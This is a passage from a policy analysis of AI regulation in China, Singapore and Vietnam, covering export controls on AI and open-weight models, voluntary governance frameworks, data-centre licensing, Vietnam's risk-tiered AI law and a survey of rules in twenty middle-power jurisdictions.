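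Indices in all four areas rose sharply in the year before the first edition. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. By 12 August, according to AI Safety in China, the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, though the change of version may account for part of the increase.

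An agency could make good use of a monitor like Concordia's, which applies the same tests to Chinese and American models and doesn't let developers choose their own questions. But Concordia has no legal powers. A developer that scores badly loses nothing except reputation, and Concordia cannot test models that companies have not released.

### Open weights and the export rules of October 2026

Beijing has gained a good deal from open-weight models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also suit start-ups, which use open releases to attract investors and talent and often lack the chips to serve millions of users themselves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes these benefits and argues that the government has not decided how to balance them against security. Xi urged countries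 to "encourage open source" in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control.

Webster points out that officials could have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, by legal or other means, so they must have considered each release acceptable. He does not expect fear of dissidents to change their minds, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the state closely monitors anyone trying to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change them. British and American government testers had rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind.

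That gap narrowed within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is short for such work, but the delay shows that a Chinese developer can stage a release for safety reasons without losing its place in the market.

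The government had been considering limits of its own. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters revealed in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, with options as far-reaching as barring public release. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which contains two separate measures. News reports have often treated them as one, so the text of MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) is the best guide.

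| | Draft export list | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A proposal, open for comment until 15 November 2026 | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Scope | 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI | The same 40 technologies |
| What an exporter must do | Obtain a licence for 26 of them; exports of the other 14 would be illegal | Register on the ministry's website before exporting |
| How long it lasts | Until the ministries revise the list again | Until the revised list takes effect |

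The draft list would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the list would also ban exports of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. General-purpose models can also find vulnerabilities, so the effect on frontier developers depends heavily on how officials define each technology.

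For most entries, the draft sets technical thresholds, and models below them could still be exported freely. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Thresholds that move with the frontier stay relevant longer than a fixed limit such as 10^26 FLOP, but they could release a model from control while it is still dangerous, as could the "state-of-the-art" condition in South Korea's Article 32.

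The export rules would also depend on how a foreigner gets access to a restricted model. If a bank in another country installed the model on its own servers, the Chinese developer would need a licence. If the developer put the model on its own cloud abroad, the licence could be automatic. If the bank only sent questions to the developer over the internet, the rules would not apply. This order makes some sense for safety, since the rules tighten as the developer loses control of the model.

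Publishing the weights gives up that control completely, yet the draft would restrict it only lightly. Open-source releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry expects to approve almost as soon as companies apply. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The ministry cites the danger that criminals or hostile groups will obtain AI hacking tools, but its licensing terms mostly protect the release of open models.

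The registration duty, the part already in force, requires even less. A company must report its own details and the recipient's, the destination country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The announcement mentions no safety test and no power to refuse. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form is poorly suited to open-weight models, which have no single recipient or destination because anyone can download them.

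The registration requirement has not noticeably slowed any company so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports, citing an account tied to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the requirement was in force.

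The draft list may be more important as a legal foundation. Chinese law had not required developers to pass a formal checkpoint before publishing a model's weights. If the list takes effect, officials will have one, and they could make an automatic licence depend on safety tests without a new law. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing is allowing the outflow of models while making clear that it can stop it. Beijing has not adopted a tiered system, but Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* raises the possibility of one, with stricter rules for some models than for others.

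### What a Chinese developer should expect

China is good at detecting breaches of its content rules because it has practice. The CAC has assessed more than a thousand services for forbidden content, and its provincial branches can question a model before launch. It has no comparable public record of testing for hacking, biological or loss-of-control risks. Such testing would require different specialists and access to versions of a model without safeguards. The state's computing hubs could report large training runs, but not those that companies carry out abroad.

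Beijing has the most to threaten with. Most of China's fines are small for a large AI company, but a suspension can be ruinous. Suppose a chatbot brings in $500 million a year, an invented figure, and officials remove it from the market for 18 months, as they did with Didi's app for new users. The developer loses $750 million. With a mere 2% chance that officials detect the breach and act on it, the expected loss is

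0.02 × $750 million = $15 million,

which is enough to justify $10 million of safety testing. A developer that earns most of its money abroad, or gives its models away to attract investors, has less to lose in this way.

It is harder to judge whether Beijing would accept the losses that come with punishing a major AI developer. The platform campaign is the best evidence in any country that a growth-minded government can punish its own leading firms. China also has several strong AI developers, so it would lose less by punishing one. But its leaders now see AI as central to their rivalry with the United States, which was never true of food delivery or tutoring, and they relaxed the earlier campaign once it threatened growth. A developer would probably expect swift punishment for a model that embarrassed the Party or damaged Chinese infrastructure, and much less punishment for one that mainly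 harmed foreigners.

Outsiders can see only parts of this system. The CAC's notice lists the services it has accepted, but not the number it has refused or any test results. The largest penalties of the platform campaign were public, and every company learned from them. Officials also apply pressure in private meetings, such as the commerce ministry's meeting with three AI companies, which Reuters reported. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, it presented the decision as its own. If officials had asked for the delay, other developers could not have known that a model with those abilities now had to wait.

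## Singapore and voluntary safeguards

Singapore governs AI mainly through guidance, which a company can ignore without breaking the law. It has no general AI law like South Korea's or filing system like China's. The government relies on guidance even though it has the capacity to regulate. Singapore scored highest of the 35 countries in Evans and Rauch's survey of bureaucracies, and the state owns most of the country's land. Since 2019 it has also tightly controlled who may build a data centre and on what terms.

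### Why officials chose guidance

Companies helped shape Singapore's AI guidance from the start. In 2018 the government set up an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data that included leaders from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, according to Ferenczy's *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (2025). The council contributed to the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore presented at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019.

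Guidance suits a country that has no frontier developer of its own and wants more foreign AI companies to invest. Officials can also revise it without going to Parliament, and they added versions for generative AI in May 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which writes most of this guidance, wants guardrails that do not stifle innovation, according to Marketing-Interactive.

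Parliament does legislate when it wants to stop a danger. In October 2024 it banned realistic fake content about candidates during elections. A social media company that disobeys an order to remove such content can be fined up to S$1 million (about $780,000).

### The guidance and the bodies behind it

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Known take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework | January 2019, revised January 2020 | None | Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank supported it early, and IMDA published company case studies |
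| Framework for AI agents | January 2026 | None | IMDA is gathering feedback and case studies |
| AI Verify testing tools | May 2022 | None | The foundation that maintains them started in 2023 with more than 60 members |
| AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Cannot compel a developer to submit a model | Has run joint tests with institutes abroad |
| Financial regulator's AI risk guidelines | Proposed November 2025 | Ignoring them is no offence, but can count against a firm in supervision | The regulator had already reviewed some banks' AI controls in 2024 |

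The original framework covers a company's internal oversight, the role of people in AI decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers. A company weighs the likelihood and severity of harm to decide how closely a person should supervise the system. An online shop might let AI recommend products by itself, while a hospital would have a doctor confirm a diagnosis.

The version for agents applies the same thinking to software that acts on a user's behalf. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. A company whose agent pays invoices might restrict the accounts it can reach and have a manager approve large payments. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),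 from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, so it does little to govern the companies that train the underlying models. Inside Privacy describes the framework as non-binding.

AI Verify lets a company run technical tests on its own system and answer a checklist about its procedures. The software then produces a report the company can show customers. There is no overall pass mark, and a good report does not guarantee that a system is safe. The first version could not test large language models, so the AI Verify Foundation added a separate toolkit for them in 2024. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is also preparing testing guidelines for AI agents.

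The government made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. The institute has led joint tests of how models behave in different languages, which matters because safeguards developed mainly in English may work less well in the region.

The financial guidelines come closest to binding rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed that boards oversee AI risks and that firms keep an inventory of their AI systems. Its supervisors can consider how well a firm follows guidelines when they assess how risky it is, so a bank that ignores them could face closer supervision.

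### Why a company might follow rules it could ignore

The case for voluntary rules rests on what companies need from the state. A bank needs a licence, a data centre operator needs land and power, and a software company may want government contracts. A company that annoys one agency may worry about its next application to another. Under voluntary rules, the fine *S* in the firm's calculation described earlier is zero, but the support it could lose, *L*, may still be large enough to make it comply.

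MAS has used its formal powers against an important company. In October 2023 a cooling failure at a data centre disrupted banking for more than 12 hours. It caused about 2.5 million failed payments and cash machine transactions, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). After that and earlier outages, MAS barred DBS, the country's largest bank, from acquiring new businesses for six months and paused its non-essential IT changes. The state investment company Temasek is DBS's largest shareholder.

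This episode gives banks reason to take MAS's guidelines on AI seriously. But the outages were public, customers complained at once, and DBS could not move its Singapore branches abroad. None of this is necessarily true of a foreign developer whose model has a hidden flaw.

### What a small hub cannot demand

To meet Singapore's requests, a company will give up at most what its business there is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has $20 billion in yearly sales, including $200 million in Singapore. If officials asked it to delay a model worldwide at a cost of $500 million in sales, it would lose less by leaving Singapore for two years. If they asked for a three-month delay in Singapore alone, it would risk at most about $50 million in sales and might well agree. Singapore can therefore influence what companies offer locally much more easily than what they train or release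 elsewhere.

In October 2026, Members of Parliament raised the same concern about data centres, asking whether stricter rules would send investment to regional rivals. Singapore also depends on other governments for its chips. In November, the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements for advanced chips sold to Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026).

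There is little evidence that the guidance has changed products. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Such tests can help a company fix a chatbot before customers rely on it, but the participants volunteered and might have tested their systems anyway. The tests also covered applications rather than the frontier models underneath them. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer delaying or changing a model because of Singapore's guidance, though officials may have privately persuaded one to do so.

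### How Singapore rationed data centres

Officials were much firmer about data centres, which used about 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of the strain on energy and land (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). Some of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. When Singapore reopened applications in 2022, companies had to compete for limited capacity.

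| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | July 2023 | August 2026 (provisionally) |
| New capacity | 80 megawatts (MW) | 200 MW |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, with 50 MW each |
| Highest permitted PUE | 1.3 | 1.25 |

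PUE, or power usage effectiveness, shows how much extra energy a site uses for cooling and other overheads:

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment.

If the computing equipment draws 50 MW, a site with a PUE of 1.25 needs 62.5 MW in total, while one with a PUE of 1.5 needs 75 MW. Over a year at full load, the more efficient site uses 109,500 MWh less (12.5 MW × 8,760 hours).

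PUE can also improve when a site becomes less efficient. A site with 40 MW of computing equipment and 10 MW of overheads has a PUE of 1.25. If wasteful servers raise the equipment's use to 50 MW and the overheads stay the same, the PUE improves to 1.2, even though the site uses more electricity for the same work. The second call therefore also set standards for the equipment. The Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) shows that applicants also had to plan for at least 50% green energy and explain what they would contribute to the economy. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* describes these sustainability requirements as more stringent than those of the first call.

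The board and IMDA received more than 20 proposals and will review the need for another call for proposals in 18 to 24 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that Singapore has no fixed ceiling on total capacity. Officials can therefore release more when they choose.

### From guidelines to licences

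Parliament unanimously passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The bill introduces one licence for the environmental performance of data centres and another for the security and resilience of the largest data centres and cloud providers. About two-thirds of the country's roughly 70 data centres will need the second licence. Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules* notes that Singapore joins China, Germany and Japan in regulating data centre efficiency by law.

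Officials had already issued advisory guidelines on resilience. After outages in 2023 and 2024, and as the economy grew more dependent on cloud services, the ministry decided it needed "a common statutory baseline". Singapore thus moved from guidance to law in a field close to AI once failures had become visible and costly.

The *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026), as introduced in September, lets IMDA enforce promises that companies made to win capacity. IMDA can demand audited reports, send officers into a site and fine an operator up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. For serious breaches, it can suspend a licence for up to a year or revoke it. For lesser ones, it can reduce how much computing power a site may run. This last penalty is useful because it lets officials punish an operator without closing a data centre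 that hospitals or banks rely on.

IMDA has yet to set the PUE limits that will apply to all licensed sites, and operators have asked for adequate time to meet them, according to Lee (2026) in *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*. The ministry promised existing sites a long enough transition period.

### Why operators believed the conditions

Operators had good reason to take the efficiency conditions seriously. They could not build without the state's approval, and officials had already turned away investment for years during the pause. With more than 20 proposals for four awards, the country lost little by refusing a weak one. Once a site is running, electricity meters can show whether it meets its target, and operators that want to expand will need approval again.

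So far, Singapore has mostly shown that it selects applicants strictly, and it has had little chance to show what it does when a winner misses its target. Equinix, which won in the first call, expected to open its data centre only by the end of 2026, more than three years after the award.

### Whether a permit could carry a safety condition

A single 50 MW site could be large enough for a frontier training run. If each Nvidia B200 chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site could run 25,000 of them. With the same assumptions about chip performance as for South Korea, the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP is

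10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4.4 × 10^6 seconds,

or about seven weeks. In practice, operators usually rent space to many customers, so one developer would rarely fill a whole site.

The criteria for the second call did not include model safety, but IMDA has some legal room to add it. The bill lets the agency attach any conditions it chooses to a data centre licence, including conditions for one operator only. However, its codes of practice for these licences can cover only energy and water efficiency, and an operator could argue that a condition on AI models falls outside the law's purpose. A legally safer route would be to invite safety commitments in the next call and write the winners' commitments into their licences. The bill expressly allows this for commitments of economic or strategic importance, and the government already wants Singapore to be known as a trusted AI hub.

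The operator would also need to know what its customers were doing. The bill makes operators responsible for the efficiency of all the computing equipment on their sites, including equipment installed by customers. A similar rule could require operators to rent space for very large training runs only to developers with a testing plan. IMDA could check that the plan exists and compare the developer's account with the site's electricity use.

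Such a condition would cover only training in Singapore. A developer could train its model in Johor or the United States and still sell it to customers in Singapore. Officials could extend the condition to the computers that answer users' requests, but a developer could also move those across the strait to Johor without slowing responses much. Officials would still depend on evaluations, despite their weaknesses, because no meter can measure whether a model is safe.

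The agencies involved also have reasons to be lenient. IMDA both develops the digital industry and regulates it. It must consider the Economic Development Board's opinion when it judges an applicant's economic value and before it punishes an operator for breaking an economic promise. An operator can appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. If a safety condition threatened a large investment, everyone with a formal say would be responsible for promoting the industry.

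### A swing state between the great powers

Singapore's foreign policy gives it another reason to prefer guidance. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes Singapore, South Korea and India as "technological swing states", which have advanced technology and can work with both the United States and China. Tran calls Singapore's strategy "selective alignment" because the country works with different partners on different tasks without joining a bloc. South Korea's strategy is "delay and hedging", which means postponing commitments that would tie it to one side.

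According to Tran, Singapore gains influence because nobody can fully inspect how a modern AI model reaches its answers. Governments and customers therefore look to audits, certificates and risk procedures, and a country that both sides trust can supply them. Singapore's data centres and undersea cables add to this influence because much of the region's data passes through them.

Some of Singapore's AI work fits this account. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who produced a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. Its national AI programme has adapted models from Google and Alibaba for Southeast Asian languages. But a country can influence standards without having power over companies. AI Verify can become popular in many countries because it is voluntary, and Tran does not show that any developer has withheld a model because of it.

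Tran concentrates on the benefits of this position, but it probably also makes binding rules harder to impose. American and Chinese developers can both accept a voluntary test, but a binding rule would require Singapore to refuse some developer's model, and that developer's government might see the refusal as taking sides. Officials therefore have an incentive to keep requirements general. Their freedom is also limited, as the new American chip restrictions show.

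International rules would ease this problem, since a developer could not escape them by leaving Singapore. Ministers pressed for such rules in the autumn of 2026. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). At the United Nations, the foreign minister called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The prime minister proposed that countries share lessons from serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

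At home, the government was still working with industry and other partners in November on safeguards and standards for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). A reporting duty in Singapore would make the prime minister's proposal more convincing. There is already a precedent in the new law, which requires major data centres and cloud providers to tell IMDA about certain cyber incidents and service disruptions. Parliament could similarly require developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models.

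### Singapore on the four tests

Singapore has poor means of detecting whether companies follow its AI guidance. A company that uses the AI Verify testing tool chooses what to test and whether to publish the report, and there is no record of companies that don't use it. Banks are an exception, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore can inspect them. Data centre operators will have to submit yearly reports, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority can have audited.

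Sanctions differ just as much. Ignoring the AI frameworks carries no penalty by itself, and losing the government's goodwill matters little to a developer that wants nothing from it. A data centre operator with $200 million in yearly turnover in Singapore could be fined $20 million. If the chance of punishment were at least 50%, that fine would be enough to deter a breach that saves the operator $10 million, even without the possible loss of its licence.

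Singapore's record is most encouraging on the third test, whether the state will accept the losses that enforcement brings. It gave up data centre investment during the pause and restricted its largest bank after repeated outages. In both cases, though, the problem hurt Singapore itself. A frontier model might mostly harm other countries, while Singapore would bear the loss if enforcement drove the developer away.

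Outsiders can see who won data centre capacity and how much, and they could see what action MAS took against DBS, but they cannot see whether an official's private request has changed an AI product. The government could make a safety condition public in the next call for data centre proposals, which may come in 2028, by listing safety commitments among the criteria and later reporting whether the winners kept them.

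## Vietnam and rules for models built abroad

Singapore could set terms for data centres because operators wanted its land and electricity. A developer that trains its models abroad with private money needs neither from most governments, though it may have millions of users in their countries. Vietnam is one of these countries. In March 2026 it became the first in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026).

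### A disputed developmental state

Pietro Masina, in *Vietnam's Development Strategies* (2006), described a government trying to follow South Korea and Taiwan while international lenders pressed it to leave more to markets. Jonathan Pincus, in *Why Doesn't Vietnam Grow Faster?* (2015), thought the state was too fragmented to follow their example. Ministries, provinces and state companies had their own business interests, and the central government could not steer investment well.

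The collapse of the shipbuilder Vinashin supports Pincus's view. In the 2000s the government built up large state-owned groups, partly modelled on the chaebol, and lent Vinashin the $750 million it had raised from its first international bond. Vinashin expanded into businesses that had little to do with shipbuilding. By 2010 it owed more than $4 billion and could not repay a foreign loan. Courts later jailed its chairman and other executives, but as with Daewoo, only after the money had been lost.

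The leadership has since concentrated authority. In 2025 it merged 63 provinces and cities into 34, which may make them easier to control. It also merged the information ministry into the Ministry of Science and Technology, but the enlarged ministry now both promotes the digital industry and leads enforcement of the AI law, the same combination of roles as in South Korea.

### What the AI law requires

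Parliament passed the law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The English text in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) divides AI systems into three levels of risk:

| Level | Which systems | Before launch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could seriously harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security | The provider classifies the system, notifies the ministry and completes a conformity assessment | Officials inspect periodically or when they suspect a violation |
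| Medium | Those that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | The provider classifies the system and notifies the ministry | Officials rely on reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
| Low | All others | The provider may publish basic information but does not have to | Officials check after an incident or complaint |

The provider is whoever offers the system under its own name, even if another company built it. A conformity assessment confirms that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An outside body must assess systems on a special list, while providers may assess their other high-risk systems themselves.

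Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* records that the science ministry opened a consultation on an implementing decree in February, and that the prime minister signed it on 30 April, one day before it took effect. Under this rule, Decree 142, a provider declares its system's risk level through a national portal, which automatically issues an identification code, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains. In China, by contrast, officials must accept a chatbot's filing before the chatbot opens to the public. Vietnam relies on the provider to classify its system honestly, although the provider is legally responsible for an inaccurate classification, according to VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026).

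The decree also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage or disruption of essential services. Providers and the organisations using their systems have 72 hours to make a first report in urgent cases and five working days in others. A fuller report is due within 15 days.

The list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 entries: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. The transport entries range from software that drives vehicles to systems that control signals, according to Báo Xây dựng's *31 hệ thống AI lĩnh vực giao thông vận tải* (2026). Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) gives examples from the other fields, including surgical robots and systems that grade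 and rank students, decide on bank loans automatically, or determine who qualifies for benefits under ethnic policy.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. Those in healthcare, education and finance have until September 2027, and the rest until March 2027. The authorities can suspend an existing system sooner if they find that it could cause serious damage.

### What Vietnam borrowed and what it left out

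Much of this follows the EU's AI Act, including the risk levels, the separate duties for providers and users, the conformity assessments and the machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and sound. Vietnam did not copy the EU's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its law has no threshold for training compute and does not require developers to test models for dangerous hacking or biological abilities. It mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should build or fund.

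The law therefore has no rules specifically for frontier developers, though some of its general duties may apply to them. The law covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains a model. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. It is less clear whether a company that trained a model in California counts as involved in AI activities in Vietnam when a Vietnamese firm builds a product on that model.

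If a bank in Vietnam uses an American model to approve loans automatically and offers the service under its own name, most of the duties fall on the bank. The loan system is high-risk and the bank is its provider, so the bank must manage the quality of training data, keep technical records and explain how the system works. The bank has never seen the American model's training data, but the law requires data management only within a provider's technical capabilities. A chatbot that the American company sells directly in Vietnam would probably be medium-risk, with duties that mainly concern transparency.

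The rules on compensation also put the burden on local companies. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it has to pay. It can recover the money from the developer only if the two have agreed to that. A large bank might insist on such a clause, and on seeing the developer's test results, before signing a contract, but a provincial hospital would have little chance of getting either.

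### Computing centres, chips and national champions

Vietnam's leaders want domestic companies to depend less on foreign ones. In December 2024 the Politburo set a goal of joining Southeast Asia's top three countries in AI research by 2030 and reserved at least 3% of the yearly state budget for science, technology and digital transformation. Several projects support that goal:

| Project | Size | Progress |
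|---|---|---|
| National chip strategy | At least 100 design companies, one small factory and ten packaging and testing plants by 2030 | The government set the targets in September 2024 |
| Viettel's chip factory near Hanoi | 27 hectares | Construction began in January 2026, with trial production planned for the end of 2027 |
| Viettel's data centres | 30 megawatts near Hanoi and 140 near Ho Chi Minh City | The first opened in 2024, and construction of the second began in 2025 |
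| FPT's AI computing centre, with Nvidia | $200 million | FPT announced the plan in April 2024 |

FPT is a private technology company, but Viettel, Vietnam's largest telecommunications company, belongs to the defence ministry. A civilian science ministry could find it awkward to discipline Viettel, and the AI law exempts systems used only for defence or security.

These projects could support useful Vietnamese models, but they would have much less computing power than frontier developers have. The larger Viettel site could draw nearly three times as much power as each of the sites Singapore awarded in 2026, but Vietnam would still have to import the AI chips to fill it, even with a first small chip factory of its own.

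The law's chapter on AI sovereignty commits the state to building shared computing capacity, data and models, including language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. A development fund can invest in AI companies, and small firms can receive vouchers for computing time. The law's articles on this support do not require recipients to pass a safety test, but the government writes the detailed terms and could add that requirement. Support would then be conditional, as it was in South Korea, but the condition would affect only companies that want Vietnamese money, and OpenAI and Moonshot do not need it.

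### Whether the ministry can enforce the law

The enforcement system was still incomplete months after the law took effect. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal for companies' notifications had not opened and that officials had announced no other way to submit them. Providers were also waiting for guidance on how to carry out conformity assessments.

The law creates neither a dedicated AI regulator nor a safety institute. The science ministry leads, while other ministries and provincial governments handle their own fields and territories. Testing bodies must be independent and technically capable, but the law sets no minimum number of inspectors and no budget for them. The same small pool of specialists may have to assess surgical robots, railway signals and loan software.

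Inspectors can demand technical files, logs and training data. But companies do not have to reveal source code or model parameters when they explain their systems, and the law gives officials no explicit right to test a model without its safeguards. An inspector could therefore check whether a bank had kept proper records without learning what the underlying model can do.

Vietnam has had little time to develop an enforcement record. The decree with the small fines described earlier takes effect only on 22 December 2026, and most existing high-risk systems have until 2027 to comply. The law requires authorities to publish inspection findings and penalties, subject to other legislation. If they do so consistently, outsiders will be able to see more than they can in South Korea, where the ministry has not published developers' safety results.

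In *Thách thức kép trong quản trị trí tuệ nhân tạo* (October 2026), Nguyễn argued that Vietnam's legal framework faces challenges from both inside and outside the country and needs timely updating. The government can revise decrees and the high-risk list faster than parliament can amend a law, so it could add duties for users of powerful models without new legislation.

### How twenty other jurisdictions regulate models they do not build

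Vietnam's choice to regulate products more than the models underneath them is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but are influential as markets or rule-makers. Its sample is the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil, Kenya and the UK. The figures below do not include Vietnam's law because Vietnam is not in the sample.

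The researchers looked for provisions on four tasks: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills, and accepted only the original texts. If they completed a search and found nothing on a task, they recorded that as a result. They used language models to help find and classify many of the provisions, but a researcher checked each one against its source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

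They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Of these provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) had more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Evaluation was even less likely to be compulsory. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models or checking claims about them, six were in binding law, and only four of those required an evaluation. Ninety allowed self-assessment, while 30 provided for an independent assessor. Few defined a passing result, so the provisions could lead to a lot of testing without ever establishing that a model was too dangerous to release.

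Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order a company to change one.

The study's main finding is that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Its detailed results are not quite consistent with this, because they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. Under that article, which mainly concerns certification, companies should try to have high-impact systems certified in advance, a much weaker requirement than the EU's duty to test. The researchers count risk assessment separately, and find that South Korea does impose binding duties on developers in that category.

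They call South Korea the only jurisdiction in their sample that wrote binding duties for developers of general-purpose models on its own initiative. But they found no channel for reporting serious incidents in either the act or its main decree. The only Korean reporting provision they counted was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A draft notice for models above the compute threshold, which was open for consultation, could fill part of this gap.

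Singapore had 27 provisions in 13 documents. It publishes unusually detailed testing methods, some of which name specific attacks, but none of its evaluation provisions binds a developer. Its framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not define that level.

The table applies the same questions to Vietnam:

| Jurisdiction | Binding duty on developers to evaluate models | Who can act on a bad result | Reporting of serious incidents |
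|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable models | The AI Office | Binding, with fines |
| South Korea | At most an effort to certify high-impact systems | The science ministry, but not the safety institute | Voluntary guidelines for financial companies, with wider rules in draft |
| Singapore | No | The safety institute has no enforcement powers | A recommendation without a defined threshold |
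| Vietnam | No | The authorities can suspend a system | Binding, with deadlines of 72 hours or five working days |

As written, Vietnam's reporting duty is stronger than that of most jurisdictions in the study. It specifies who receives reports, defines a serious incident and sets deadlines. According to Schwab and colleagues, no provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents, but this would not have been true if they had included Vietnam. However, reporting accidents does not replace testing models before release.

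The 22% figure measures the form of the rules, which can differ from their practical force. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates could risk its licence by ignoring the central bank's guidance. The figure also counts minor and major binding duties equally. It is good evidence that few governments have legislated for model developers, but weaker evidence about how companies behave.

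### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that such countries should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. His criticism includes rules for market access. He thinks companies cannot realistically build a separate model for each market, so a strict condition for entering an important one in effect regulates development.

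He doubts that foreign governments could enforce such a rule once it became burdensome. A developer could ask the American administration for help, and most of these countries have reason to fear retaliation. He argues that Europe's data protection law spread because officials built it up while few politicians were paying attention, whereas AI is now a central political and economic issue everywhere. He considers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models effective but expects little enforcement if it becomes burdensome.

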